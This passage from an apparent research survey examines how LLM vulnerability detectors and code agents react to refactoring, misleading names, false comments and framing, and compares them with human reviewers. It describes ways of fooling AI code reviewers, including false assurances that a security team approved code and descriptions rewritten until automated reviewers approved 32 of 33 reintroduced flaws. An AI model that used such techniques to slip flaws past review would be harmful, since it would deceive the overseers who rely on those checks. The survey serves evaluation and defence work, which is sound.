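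Dead code and added comments also make the input longer. This matters most for small detectors, many of which read only the first 512 tokens. Li, Qi and colleagues found that in 27% of PrimeVul's pairs, the parts of the vulnerable and patched functions that fit within this limit were identical. An insertion near the top of a function can push the flaw past the limit, so the detector misses it because it never received that code. Placing the insertion after the flaw would avoid this.

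Memorization could also explain the fall in accuracy. If the training data included a well-known vulnerable function and its CVE entry, the model might recognize the text without analyzing it, and renaming could prevent this. The fall would then show that the original score was too high. Memorization is unlikely to explain Ullah and colleagues' results, because they wrote the edited programs themselves. For public datasets, researchers could apply the same edits to vulnerabilities published after the model's training and see whether accuracy falls by as much.

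Including edited copies of the same functions in a test set can make the evidence look stronger than it is. *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (2026) describes a test set that grew sevenfold through renaming, dead code and added comments. Because versions of the same function are not independent samples, the margin of error should depend on the number of original functions.

The most serious problem is that many editing tools change what the code does. Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025), in *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, found 94 supposedly behavior-preserving edits in 28 publications. They implemented 39 of them, from four publications, inspected up to 20 edited functions for each, and found that 23 changed the code's behavior. Even the loop rewrite shown for `set_label` can change behavior. If a `for` loop contains a `continue` statement, a careless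 conversion to `while` skips the step that increases the counter, and the program may never leave the loop.

A changed verdict on edited code could be correct if the edit accidentally removed the flaw. This is a particular concern for Li, Li and colleagues' results, because GPT-4o wrote their edits. The C files averaged 256 lines, and GPT-4o could easily have removed the flaw by accident when virtualizing them, which meant turning a whole file into instructions for an invented interpreter. The Solidity contracts averaged only 35 lines, and virtualization barely affected DeepSeek-R1's results on them. This difference would be consistent with GPT-4o having failed mainly on the longer files, although longer virtualized code is also harder to analyze. Running a known attack against the original and edited versions would show whether the flaw had survived.

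## Tests with misleading names, comments and documentation

Renaming `len` to `c` takes information away from the reader. A misleading name or comment adds information that is false. Here is the unpatched `set_label` with a new name and a comment:

```c
/* Callers guarantee len < sizeof(it->label). */
void set_label_checked(struct item *it, const char *src, size_t len) {
    memcpy(it->label, src, len);
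    it->label[len] = '\0';
}
```

The name implies that the function checks its input, but the body shows that it doesn't, so a reviewer who trusted the name would be wrong. The comment is harder to judge because it concerns code that the reviewer may not have. A programmer who knows the callers might reasonably believe the comment. A careful reviewer who can't see the callers would report that the function is safe only if the comment is true.

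Sometimes a comment is the only evidence of what the code should do. *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing* (Vitale, Guglielmi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `return sorted(list)`, which is correct only if the sort should be case-sensitive. Similarly, a comment saying that only administrators may call a function can reveal a missing permission check. In the paper's experiment, comments made bug-fixing models up to three times as accurate when both the training and test code had them. This is a best case, because a language model wrote the comments from the fixed version of each program, so they may have hinted at the repair.

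Comments can also be false without anyone meaning to deceive. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) warns that stale comments and inconsistent documentation can influence the reviews and repairs that models write.

### A test of false comments

*LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (Thornton, 2026) tested whether comments can make models miss flaws. The benchmark has 100 short vulnerable programs: 50 in Python, 30 in JavaScript and 20 in Java. Each has up to eight versions that differ only in their comments.

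| Comments | Samples |
| --- | --- |
| None | 100 |
| Accurate, with warnings about the flaw | 100 |
| Neutral descriptions | 100 |
| Subtly false descriptions, such as calling an unsafe database query "parameterized" | 100 |
| False assurances, such as a claim that a security team approved the code | 100 |
| Detailed but invented review records | 30 |
| Long comments on other parts of the code | 30 |
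| False technical arguments that cite real standards | 30 |

Five commercial models reviewed all eight versions. Three open models reviewed only the uncommented code and the code with false assurances. An answer counted as a detection if it contained a keyword for the flaw. In the table, "lost" means the model detected the flaw without comments but missed it with false assurances, and "gained" means the reverse.

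| Model | Detected, no comments | Detected, false assurances | Lost | Gained | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.0% | 94.0% | 1 | 0 | 1.000 |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.0% | 91.9% | 3 | 2 | 1.000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.9% | 91.9% | 4 | 4 | 1.000 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 89.0% | 93.0% | 1 | 5 | 0.219 |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 96.1% | 92.0% | 5 | 2 | 0.453 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.0% | 71.0% | 12 | 11 | 1.000 |
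| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70.0% | 72.0% | 10 | 12 | 0.832 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 53.0% | 58.0% | 12 | 17 | 0.458 |

The p-values come from an exact McNemar test. No difference is close to significant, and four of the eight models did at least as well with the false assurances as without them.

Thornton argues that 100 samples would almost always reveal a 10-point loss. The calculation assumes about ten lost detections and none gained. That is reasonable for Claude, whose result changed on one sample, but not for the open models, whose results changed on 22 to 29. With that many changes in both directions, an open model's net loss would have needed to reach 11 to 13 points to be significant. Each condition ran only once, at temperature 0.3, so the comments may have caused many of these changes or none.

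The eight results are more convincing when combined. Across 773 comparisons, the models lost 48 detections and gained 53, so an average loss of more than about 3 percentage points is unlikely on these samples.

Thornton also concludes that elaborate comments work no better than simple ones, but the evidence is weak. Only the first 30 samples had elaborate comments, and none of those were in Java. Without comments, the commercial models found 98% of the flaws in these samples, compared with 90.5% in the other samples. With 30 samples, the result would be significant only if a model missed at least six flaws it had found without comments and found no new ones, a 20-point drop.

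The keyword scoring may have hidden some losses in detection. If a comment denies that the code has SQL injection, a model that repeats the denial could get credit for a detection. The uncommented version contains no denial to repeat, so applying the same keywords to both versions doesn't ensure that scoring bias cancels out, contrary to Thornton's argument. An audit found this error in one of 14 answers about code with elaborate comments, a sample too small to show how common it is.

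The flaws were also fairly obvious. Thornton wrote the samples, most of them 15 to 60 lines long with a single flaw, and confirmed that static analyzers could detect every flaw. When a program visibly pastes user input into a database command, a misleading comment has to outweigh strong evidence. False assurances misled several models (three) on only one sample, which had a subtler flaw in a multi-step Java authorization check. One sample is weak evidence, but a false assurance would be most likely to matter when the flaw is subtle.

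### Removing comments or telling the model to distrust them

Thornton advises against deleting all comments before a review as a defense against false assurances, because DeepSeek Chat's detection rate fell from 93% to 89% when the comments were removed. The proposed explanation is that weaker models rely on comments for helpful context.

This is weak evidence that deleting comments hurts detection. DeepSeek also detected 89% of vulnerabilities in the original uncommented samples, so the drop is the same 4-point difference that wasn't significant in the main comparison. The deleted comments were false, so they can't have helped by describing the code accurately, but their security vocabulary may have prompted closer analysis or produced extra keyword matches. Claude and GPT-5.2 improved by 3 and 4 points after the deletion, although the mix of samples may have differed. Thornton didn't test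 deletion on the three open models, which were the weakest.

In a control experiment in *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors* (2026), by contrast, removing comments and preprocessor lines from ordinary vulnerable functions led Llama 3.1 8B to flag 133 that it had previously missed, an increase of 8.6%. Preprocessor lines can affect what a program does, so removing the comments may not explain the whole change. The functions were all vulnerable, so Llama may just have become more likely to flag any code, vulnerable or not.

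Another option is to keep the comments and warn the model about them. The five commercial models in Thornton's test lost 4 detections to false assurances when told to treat all comments as untrusted, compared with 14 without the instruction. They lost 10 when told instead to trace data through the program step by step. The warning looks useful, but the benchmark contains no safe code, so the warning's effect on false alarms is unknown. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) gives its Claude Code agents a similar instruction: "do not infer safety from stated intent."

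Thornton got the highest detection rate, 96.9%, by adding findings from static analyzers to the prompt. Since those tools could detect every planted flaw, the prompts may have already contained many of the answers.

### Comments that call code correct

Comments had much larger effects when models judged whether code was correct. Moon and colleagues added the comment "Correct code" to some programming solutions and comments describing the wrong task to others. The table shows the percentages of correct and incorrect Python solutions that each model accepted, in that order.

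| Model | No comments | "Correct code" | Wrong task described |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 85 / 37 | 92 / 49 | 61 / 18 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 80 / 37 | 88 / 48 | 69 / 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64 / 19 | 83 / 35 | 49 / 15 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49 / 17 | 83 / 42 | 25 / 7 |

"Correct code" made every model accept more solutions of both kinds, and the wrong descriptions made every model accept fewer. These effects look mostly like shifts in the threshold for accepting a solution. Believing "Correct code" is plainly an error, since the phrase gives no reason for its claim. Accepting fewer solutions because of the wrong descriptions is less clearly an error, because a reviewer might reasonably suspect code whose comments describe a different problem.

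Asking Gemini to write test cases first helped with only one of these. The wrong descriptions lowered its acceptance of correct solutions by 3 points instead of 11, but "Correct code" still raised it by 8 points. Gemini's accuracy on the uncommented solutions also fell, from 72% to 67%.

Moon and colleagues found that even replacing variable names with random 24-letter strings raised the share of incorrect Python solutions that Gemini accepted by nearly 12 percentage points. An experiment on false names therefore needs a version with neutral names to separate the effect of the false meaning from the effect of losing the original name.

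### Misleading names

Renaming a variable can make a repair model fail even when the new name isn't misleading. In *SeCuRepair*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report that the repair model VulMaster correctly fixed a C function by adding a missing check. When they renamed one variable from `plenbytes` to `nbytes`, VulMaster produced an irrelevant change instead. After renaming, the trained repair models they tested failed to produce valid patches in 40% to 70% of cases.

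The new name was accurate, so this result shows reliance on a familiar name, not the effect of a misleading one. Some of the original repairs may also have been nearly memorized. In a separate test, Yang and colleagues put all of each project's functions in either the training data or the test data, and exact matches with the human fix fell by almost 90%.

Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, separated the effect of removing meaningful names from the effect of using misleading ones. They replaced the names in each program with similar names, then with placeholders such as `var0`, and then with names from an unrelated program. They tested older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, on tasks such as summarizing and completing code.

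Performance generally fell as the names became less informative and then misleading. The models' answers also tended to move toward the meaning of the false names, which a loss of information alone wouldn't explain. The effect was smaller when the models had to infer a variable's type and could work it out from nearby code. Shen and colleagues argue that models give names too much weight when the code contradicts them. They don't think models should ignore names, since names are usually informative.

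The best evidence on how false names affect security verdicts comes from *SoK*, which uses tests that Ullah and colleagues designed in 2023. The researchers started with 100 safe and 100 vulnerable functions in both C and C++, then named the safe ones "vulnerable" and the vulnerable ones "non-vulnerable". In other tests, they added a sanitizing call that didn't remove the flaw, or a risky library call that the program used safely.

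The false function names and the ineffective sanitizing calls usually pushed verdicts in the expected direction. Giving variables alarming names had little effect. The risky library calls made Claude 4, Gemini and Qwen3 flag more code, but made the other models flag less. Averaged over the tests, accuracy fell by 19% for Gemini, 15% for Claude 4 and 13% for o3, relative to its original level. GPT-4o's fell by only 4%, partly because its original accuracy on one of the tests was already low.

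One table in the paper lists vulnerable functions under the test meant for safe ones, and vice versa. This is probably a labeling mistake, because if the labels were correct, accurate names would have lowered accuracy.

Names can also inflate benchmark scores. In *Benchmarking LLM-Based Static Analysis for Secure Smart Contract Development*, Susan, Arusoaie and Lucanu (2026) point out that many test sets of smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) contain names that hint at the flaw. They tested 15 models on matched vulnerable and safe contracts and attribute many of the false positives to reliance on such names. A model that reacts to the name is marked correct on the vulnerable contract but wrongly flags the matching safe one.

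### Why the results disagree

The age of the models can't be the whole explanation, because Thornton and *SoK* both tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. False assurances left its detection rate unchanged in Thornton's test, but in *SoK* Gemini lost more accuracy than any other model. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) found that models trained to reason are harder to mislead with false names, but *SoK* still found a clear drop for o3, which is one of these models.

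A more likely reason is the difficulty of the flaws. Gemini found 92% of Thornton's flaws without comments, so the code usually contained strong evidence. *SoK* took functions from real projects, and the language models' F1 on the unedited code was only 0.61 to 0.66. A name can more easily change a judgment when the evidence is less clear. Thornton's open models don't fit this explanation well, since they missed 28% to 47% of the flaws and still showed no net loss. Many of their judgments did change, in both directions, so there may have been an effect on particular samples, but these changes don't demonstrate it.

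The form of the answer may also matter. Thornton's models listed whatever flaws they found, so a comment could mislead them only by keeping a flaw off the list entirely. The models in *SoK* and in Moon and colleagues' experiment gave a yes-or-no judgment, which a small shift in threshold can reverse. A function's name may also influence models more than a comment does, but neither security study compared the two on the same code.

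A plausible claim about how the code works may affect a model differently from a blunt claim of approval. In *ALIBI* (2026), comments tailored to the code suppressed correct reports of null pointer flaws. Liu and Gao's false notes from an analysis tool were also specific and misled several models. Thornton used fixed comments and names the lack of adaptive ones as a limitation, so the null result applies only to generic assurances about fairly obvious flaws.

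## Evidence on newer models, longer reasoning and agents

Companies have since replaced many of the models tested in the experiments on framing and code edits, and most of the tested models answered without tools. Newer models, models that reason for longer, and agents that can run the code might change their verdicts less often. Comparing results across studies can't show whether they do, because the studies also differ in their code, prompts and scoring. The useful comparisons come from single studies that ran old and new models, or one model with different settings, on the same code.

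### Older and newer models

Researchers knew language models were sensitive to irrelevant prompt details before anyone tested this in security review. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) studied formatting. According to *Quantifying and Improving the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Against Spurious Features* (2025), other work found that language style and the order of answer options also matter.

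*Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) attributes part of this sensitivity to scoring. If a scoring program accepts only one form of answer, a prompt that changes the model's wording can lower its score without changing its conclusion. The missing verdicts in Camarato and colleagues' experiment show that this can happen in security studies too. Scoring probably doesn't explain the effects that Shahriar and colleagues measured, because every prompt required the same structured output and their software repeated any query whose answer it couldn't read.

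Three of the framing experiments included an older and a newer model from the same company.

| Experiment and measure | Older model | Newer model | Reservation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shahriar and colleagues, average recall gap over six pairs of framings in C and C++ | Llama 3.3: 31.6 points | Llama 4: 17.3 points | Llama 4 flagged 91% of all functions under the neutral prompt |
| Alexopoulos and colleagues, detections lost under the strong assurance | Claude 3.5 Haiku: 59.9 points | Claude Opus 4.5: 6.9 points | Haiku is also a smaller model |
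| Liu and Gao, detections lost under false assurances | kimi-k2.6: no clear loss | kimi-k3: 19 points | kimi-k2.6 flagged 79% of the functions under true notes |

The newer model was more stable in two of the three comparisons and less stable in the third. Llama 4's average gap was also about half of Llama 3.3's in Java and Python. But a model that already flags nearly everything can't flag much more. And when the prompts described different stakes, Llama 4's gap in C and C++ was as large as Llama 3.3's.

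A model's age also poorly predicts its sensitivity to framing when models from different companies are compared. The strong assurance lowered detection by 16 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash and by 22 points for the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5. Thornton's test of false comments can't show a trend because none of the models tested had a significant loss in detection.

### Reasoning before the verdict

Liu and Gao ran the cleanest test of reasoning's effect, using DeepSeek's flash model with reasoning off and on. These are its results on 374 functions without analyzer notes. The false positive rates are approximations calculated from the published overall flagging rates.

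| DeepSeek flash model | Recall | False positive rate | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without reasoning | 45% | 27% | 18 |
| With reasoning | 78% | 60% | 18 |

Reasoning made the model much more likely to flag code but hardly changed how well it separated vulnerable functions from patched ones. Liu and Gao used the low reasoning setting because the reasoning models often used up 32,000 tokens before reaching a verdict at the default setting. Longer reasoning might have had a different effect.

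False assurances didn't mislead the model when reasoning was on, but that may be due more to its high flagging rate than to careful checking. Its written answers disputed only 14% of the false assurances, half the share it disputed without reasoning. It may have rejected others during its reasoning without saying so in the answer.

An earlier study, *Reasoning with LLMs for Zero-Shot Vulnerability Detection* (Zibaeirad, 2025), compared ordinary models with models trained to reason. It tested ten open models, including two versions of DeepSeek-R1, on 593 vulnerabilities from large C and C++ projects such as the Linux kernel. The shortest of the four prompts asked only whether the code contained a named CWE class. The others asked for a six-step analysis, a written thinking section, or written thinking followed by a check of the first conclusion.

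The table gives the average share of vulnerable samples judged correctly, then the share of patched samples judged correctly, in percent.

| Models | Yes or no | Six steps | Written thinking | Thinking and checking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General (3) | 40 / – | 40 / 59 | 54 / 52 | 59 / 47 |
| Specialized in code (5) | 23 / – | 52 / 50 | 58 / 49 | 61 / 58 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2) | 66 / – | 33 / 66 | 51 / 57 | 49 / 73 |

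The dashes replace figures that look wrong. With the yes-or-no prompt, one Qwen model judged 0.3% of the vulnerable samples correctly. If it answered "no" nearly every time, it should have judged nearly all the patched samples correctly, but its published score on them is 49.9%. A model that gave the same answers for both versions would have a patched score of 100% minus its vulnerable score. For eight of the ten models, the published patched score is within about a point of half that value, so a calculation error seems likely.

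The two R1 reasoning models were less sensitive to the prompt than the other eight models across all four prompts, but not when the yes-or-no prompt is excluded. Across all four, the share of vulnerable samples they recognized varied by 26 and 40 points, compared with 37 to 70 points for the others. Most of that difference comes from the yes-or-no prompt, with which several of the other models recognized almost no vulnerable samples. Across the remaining three prompts, the R1 models varied by 20 and 26 points and the others by 2 to 34.

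When the prompt asked for a check, the R1 models' two rates averaged 61% and the code models' averaged 60%. The R1 models answered "not sure" more often, which counted as an error. They leaned toward clearing code with this prompt, whereas reasoning made DeepSeek's flash model flag more, so reasoning doesn't always shift verdicts in the same direction.

Training a model to write out its reasoning may make its vulnerability judgments less sensitive to code edits. In *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, edits lowered the F1 of models trained this way by no more than 1.1 points in most cases. However, almost all of these models had a lower F1 than the same models trained without explicit reasoning.

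### Agents on refactored programs

*Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether ordinary refactoring (reorganizing code without changing what it does) affects agents that search for flaws. They used CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 known flaws in 188 open-source projects. To succeed, an agent must write an input that crashes the vulnerable version of a program but not the patched one.

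The idea came from neighboring versions of the same programs. In Mongoose, a networking library, one commit moved the code that copies and transmits data into a helper function, which left two related calls in separate files. The agent found the flaw in the version before this commit, but in the version after it, the agent followed false leads until its budget ran out.

The same could happen to `set_label` if a programmer moved its `memcpy` call into a helper in another file. The overflow would still be there, but a reviewer would have to connect the two files to see it.

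To collect realistic edits, Zhu and colleagues began with a public set of about 700,000 commits and kept 2,047 substantial changes to C and C++ code. A language model described each change in general terms, such as moving repeated cleanup code into a helper function. Grouping similar descriptions gave 48 kinds of refactoring, and the experiments used the 21 most common. Another agent then applied these refactorings to the test programs without being given the flaw's location.

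Zhu and colleagues checked the edited programs more thoroughly than most earlier studies had:

- They rebuilt each program and ran its own tests.
- They fuzzed the original for 48 hours, which means feeding it large numbers of automatically generated inputs. They then replayed the collected inputs on the edited version and compared the outputs.
- They ran the known attack on the edited version to confirm that the flaw was still there.
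- They read all 63 edits to three of the programs. They judged 58 equivalent, and the other five changed only how the code handles null values.

These checks don't prove equivalence, but replaying the attack does show that the flaw survived the edits.

They tested nine combinations of seven models and three harnesses. On average, the agents succeeded in 32.8% of runs on the original code. This fell to 26.9% after six standard edits, such as removing comments and inserting dead code, and to 19.1% after the natural refactorings.

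| Model and harness | Original code | After natural refactorings | Relative loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 63.3% | 36.8% | 42% |
| GPT-6 Sol, Codex | 53.3% | 32.2% | 40% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, Claude Code | 48% | 22% | 55% |
| GPT-6 Sol, Claude Code | 30.0% | 16.7% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 26.7% | 17.6% | 34% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, DeepSeek Harness | 26.7% | 17.6% | 34% |
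| GPT-6 Sol, DeepSeek Harness | 20.0% | 11.5% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 16.7% | 11.7% | 30% |
| GLM-5.3, Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.2% | 38% |

GPT-6 Sol lost about the same share of its successes as the older GPT-5.6 Sol in the same harness. Claude Mythos 5.2 did best of the models in Claude Code but lost the largest share of its successes. Stronger models were therefore no more stable than weaker ones, although they still found more flaws in the refactored code. Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Sol are the newest models in these comparisons. None of the comparisons includes Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4.

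The choice of harness affected success even more than the refactorings did. GPT-6 Sol succeeded in 53% of runs with Codex but only 20% with DeepSeek Harness. The refactorings reduced its success rate by a similar proportion in all three harnesses, 40% to 44%.

Larger edits did not do more harm. The most harmful refactoring, which replaces manual memory management in C++ with objects that release memory automatically, changed a median of 368 lines. Another, which introduces new names alongside the old ones, changed more than 7,000 lines and did less harm.

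Renaming variables cut GPT-5.6 Sol's success to 30%, an unusually large effect for one of the standard edits. The agent that renamed them sometimes chose misleading names. Success fell less when a fixed program did the renaming, which suggests that the misleading names caused part of the drop.

### How far the refactoring results reach

Zhu and colleagues chose tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved with Codex within 20 minutes. This selection favors Codex in the comparison of harnesses and could also exaggerate the effect of refactoring. If success varies between versions of a program, choosing programs whose original version was easy will make the other versions look harder on average.

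The researchers also tested three of the agents on eight more tasks picked at random. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate fell from 66.7% to 36.6%, DeepSeek's from 20.8% to 9.8%, and Claude Opus 5's from 8.3% to 2.6%. The drop therefore doesn't depend on the original selection of tasks, though eight tasks is a small sample.

The main test was small too. Most of its success rates are multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests about ten tasks with three runs each. The statistical tests use the nine agents as the sample, so they support the conclusion that refactoring these programs hurts the performance of agents in general, but they provide much weaker evidence about other programs.

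Part of the drop could have occurred because the agent recognized the published code from its training data, in which case any change to the code would hurt it. Undoing a refactoring, for example by moving a helper function's code back into its callers, hurt the agent about as much as applying one. If one style of code were easier to analyze, changing the code in one of those directions should have helped. Zhu and colleagues did not test whether familiarity with the code explains the drop.

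Their outcome also differs from a verdict flip. The prompt told the agent that the program contained a vulnerability, so "safe" was never a correct answer. An agent that identified the right flaw could still fail by getting the attack input wrong. The results show that refactoring makes it harder to demonstrate a flaw, which is a stricter test than saying one exists.

### More budget, repeats and reasoning effort

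By default, the GPT-5.6 Sol agent had a budget of $2 per task and used high reasoning effort. Zhu and colleagues also tested it with more resources, using the two refactorings that had lowered its performance most in each of three categories.

| Setting | Original code | Refactored code | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Default | 63% | About 30% | About 33 |
| Budget of $8 | About 63% | About 42% | About 20 |
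| Maximum reasoning effort, $2 | 58.3% | 33.2% | 25.1 |

They conclude that more computing doesn't close the gap, which is true within these limits, but the larger budget narrowed it considerably. Success on the original code stopped rising at $2, while success on the refactored code rose until $4. Some of the drop in success at the default setting therefore occurred because the refactored code took more work, which the agent could complete with a larger budget.

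On the original code, the agent's success rate at finding flaws rose from 20% with no reasoning to 63% with high reasoning effort. Maximum effort did slightly worse than high effort, probably because long reasoning used up the fixed budget. On the refactored code, no setting did better than 33%, so success still depended on how the code was written.

The gap stayed between 32.8 and 34.8 points when averaged over one, three, six or nine runs per task, so chance is unlikely to explain it. An attacker or auditor who kept the best of nine attempts would find more flaws than these averages suggest.

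The agent couldn't easily undo the changes. In another test, it first spent up to $8 rewriting the refactored code to make the flaw easier to find. Even when Zhu and colleagues told it which refactoring they had applied, its success rose by only 3.5 points, compared with 25.9 points for the same help on code with the standard edits.

They also examined 109 failed runs by this agent on six tasks. The agent ran out of budget in 20% of them, and in the other 80% it wrote an attack input that didn't work and stopped. Failed runs produced fewer tokens on average than successful ones.

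### Bug-fixing agents on equivalent repositories

In *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) ran each agent 20 times on the original repository and once on each of 20 edited versions, to separate run-to-run variation from the effect of an edit. The difference between the two success rates estimates the average effect of the edits.

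If an agent succeeds in 16 of 20 runs on the original and 13 of 20 on the edited versions, the estimated effect is a drop of 15 points, but for a single task that could still be chance. With 20 runs on each side, only differences of about 25 points or more are clear.

The August 2026 study covered 17,280 runs, using four models and two harnesses on 54 Python bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. Each edited version combined three of 14 behavior-preserving edits, chosen at random, and had to give the same test results as the original.

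Success fell by at most 6.7 percentage points. The drop was statistically significant in 6 of the 16 combinations of model, harness and benchmark, more than chance would likely produce. Much of the effect came from a few tasks, and three of them accounted for about two-thirds of the largest drop.

The ranking of models by robustness changed with the harness. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen 3.6 had the smallest loss of the four models with mini-SWE agent, a simple harness (0.2 points), and the largest with OpenCode (5.2 points). On SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 had the study's largest loss with mini-SWE agent but the smallest of the four models with OpenCode.

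One reason is that the harness determines how an agent searches a repository and how much text it reads at each step, so an edit can interfere with an agent in one harness but not in another. In one run, Opus searched for a word from the bug report and found several unused strings that the researchers had planted. In the SWE-bench Pro tasks they solved, agents in OpenCode spent 5% to 7% more per step on edited code, while the cost with mini-SWE agent barely changed.

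Some of the reordering is probably noise. Most of the drops were only a few points, and ten of the 16 were not distinguishable from zero, so a repeat of the study could easily produce a different order. The safer conclusion is that a model's robustness score in one harness is not good evidence of its robustness in another.

Agents sometimes noticed that the code looked odd. In one case, MiniMax M2.5 checked the commit history, found that the latest commit had introduced the edits, and reversed them before fixing the bug. Such runs make the measured effect smaller than it would be if the edits had been in the code from the start.

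### Whether running the code helps

None of these studies compared the same agent with and without permission to run the program. Zhu and colleagues told their agents only to read the source, not to build or run the project. Under the benchmark's own prompt, an agent can test its input and is instructed to stop once the program crashes. Four-fifths of the failed runs ended with an invalid input. An agent that could test its input would detect most of these failures, although it might still not find the flaw.

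In *Capture the Flags*, Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) found that agents with tools did well after simple edits to code. They rewrote 16 Python security puzzles in 24 versions each and gave nine models access to tools. Each puzzle hides a secret text that the agent must recover. Changing names in the code or inserting one kind of unused code had little effect. The average score was 88.5% with added loops, 64.0% with four kinds of insertion combined, and 28.4% after a program encrypted text in the code and compressed it.

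Setting reasoning to high made little difference for the four models tested at different reasoning settings. But the tasks were small puzzles that earlier models could solve, and some required only running a script or removing a check. An agent can solve such a puzzle without understanding much of the code, so the results don't show that running code would help as much with a large C program.

An agent also has to interpret the results it gets. In one run by Mahmud and colleagues, a test failed after Kimi K2.5 edited the code. The agent attributed the failure to a harmless string that the researchers had split in two, concluded that its own change was correct, and submitted a wrong fix.

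Running code should reduce false alarms more than missed flaws, because a crash can confirm a flaw, but code that runs without crashing may still have one. A false assurance that the code is safe could still lead an agent to stop looking for flaws.

Agents that can search a whole project are also open to this kind of persuasion. Alexopoulos and colleagues submitted changes that reintroduced 33 known flaws into copies of projects reviewed by one of two automated tools, Claude Code or CodeRabbit. They rewrote the accompanying description after each rejection and eventually got 32 of the 33 changes approved. Removing the descriptions restored detection in every affected case, so the greater chance of a lucky approval over repeated attempts doesn't fully explain the result.

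## Experiments on human security reviewers

Human reviewers also find different flaws depending on how the task is presented. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people, most with at least three years of professional experience, to review a 160-line Java change online. The change handled user registration and contained two vulnerabilities. After a database error, it wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also hashed passwords with MD5, an outdated algorithm that attackers can break quickly.

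The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. The control group received no instruction about security. The other three learned that the researchers were interested in security issues and read a definition of a vulnerability. One of these three groups also had to work through a general checklist, and another had to work through a shorter one with only the questions relevant to this change.

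| What reviewers received | Reviewers | Found the logged password | Found the use of MD5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No security instruction | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Security instruction | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| Instruction and 22-question checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| Instruction and 7-question tailored checklist | 41 | 46% | 68% |

Braz and colleagues report that the instruction made reviewers eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but this is a ratio of odds, not of probabilities. Across both flaws, the control group made 8 of 66 possible detections (12%) and the other groups made 127 of 234 (54%), a rate about four and a half times as high.

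The evidence that checklists add nothing is weaker. For the logged password, the published estimates are consistent with the tailored checklist doing anything from cutting the odds of detection by 60% to more than tripling them, compared with the instruction alone. Checklists may also do little for people who lack the relevant knowledge. One participant who missed the MD5 flaw had considered the algorithm and thought it was a good choice.

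Other studies suggest that reviewers tend not to think about security unless someone mentions it. In *Code Reviewing as Methodology for Online Security Studies with Developers*, Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues (2021) asked freelancers to review code that stored passwords and prompted half of them to consider security. The prompt significantly increased their attention to it. Almost half of all participants wanted to release the insecure code.

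### Whether the instruction improved discrimination

*Less is More* measured recall but doesn't report how often reviewers flagged harmless lines. The code had no safe version, but the researchers read every remark, so they could have counted the false alarms.

Counting false objections to a sound algorithm would help show whether the instruction improved discrimination or only lowered reviewers' threshold for objecting. Suppose 5% of uninstructed reviewers would object to a sound algorithm. Under the threshold model used for language models, a lower threshold alone could explain the rise in recall from 21% to 61% if the false positive rate also rose to about 29%. If it rose only to 10%, the instruction would have improved discrimination too.

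A pure threshold shift seems unlikely here, because reviewers got credit only if they identified the particular flaw. Control participants most often said they missed the logged password because they had focused on something other than security. Someone reading for style may never consider whether a log entry is dangerous, and an instruction that makes them consider it can help them notice flaws they would otherwise miss.

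The comparison with models also depends on the baseline. Shahriar and colleagues' neutral prompt already asks whether the code is vulnerable, so it resembles the task of the instructed reviewers, not that of the control group. Adding a warning about breaches to that prompt had a negligible average effect. This doesn't conflict with the large effect of the instruction on people, because it was the first mention of security they received.

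An earlier experiment suggests that a warning can change both what people look for and how readily they report it. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) gave 146 people a Java code change for managing employees' vacations. They randomly assigned 80 to a version with an SQL injection and 66 to a version that failed to reject negative numbers. In the first review, 52 people (65%) found the SQL injection and 14 (21%) found the unchecked number.

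The researchers then told everyone that the change contained a vulnerability, without naming its type, and invited those who had missed it to look again. Of the remaining 28 people, 13 found the SQL injection, and of the remaining 52, 7 found the unchecked number. Most said they had needed a reminder to think about security, but three had noticed the SQL injection earlier and hadn't been confident that it was a problem. The warning seems to have made these three more willing to report a suspicion, which helped because theirs was correct. A similar warning could also lead people to report unfounded suspicions.

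Everyone had also answered questions about security between the two reviews, and no group took a second look without a warning. Some of the 20 new detections might have occurred without the warning. Eight explanations for missing the unchecked number came from people who had mistaken an ordinary logic bug for the vulnerability. A yes-or-no test would have scored these people as correct, just as it does when a model flags vulnerable code for the wrong reason.

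Some research on checklists outside security did count false alarms. *Less is More* cites a study by Oladele and Adedayo in which a checklist helped undergraduates find more issues and halved their false positives compared with unguided reading. That would mean the checklist made them better at telling real issues from false ones. *Less is More* also cites three other studies that found no significant advantage for checklists.

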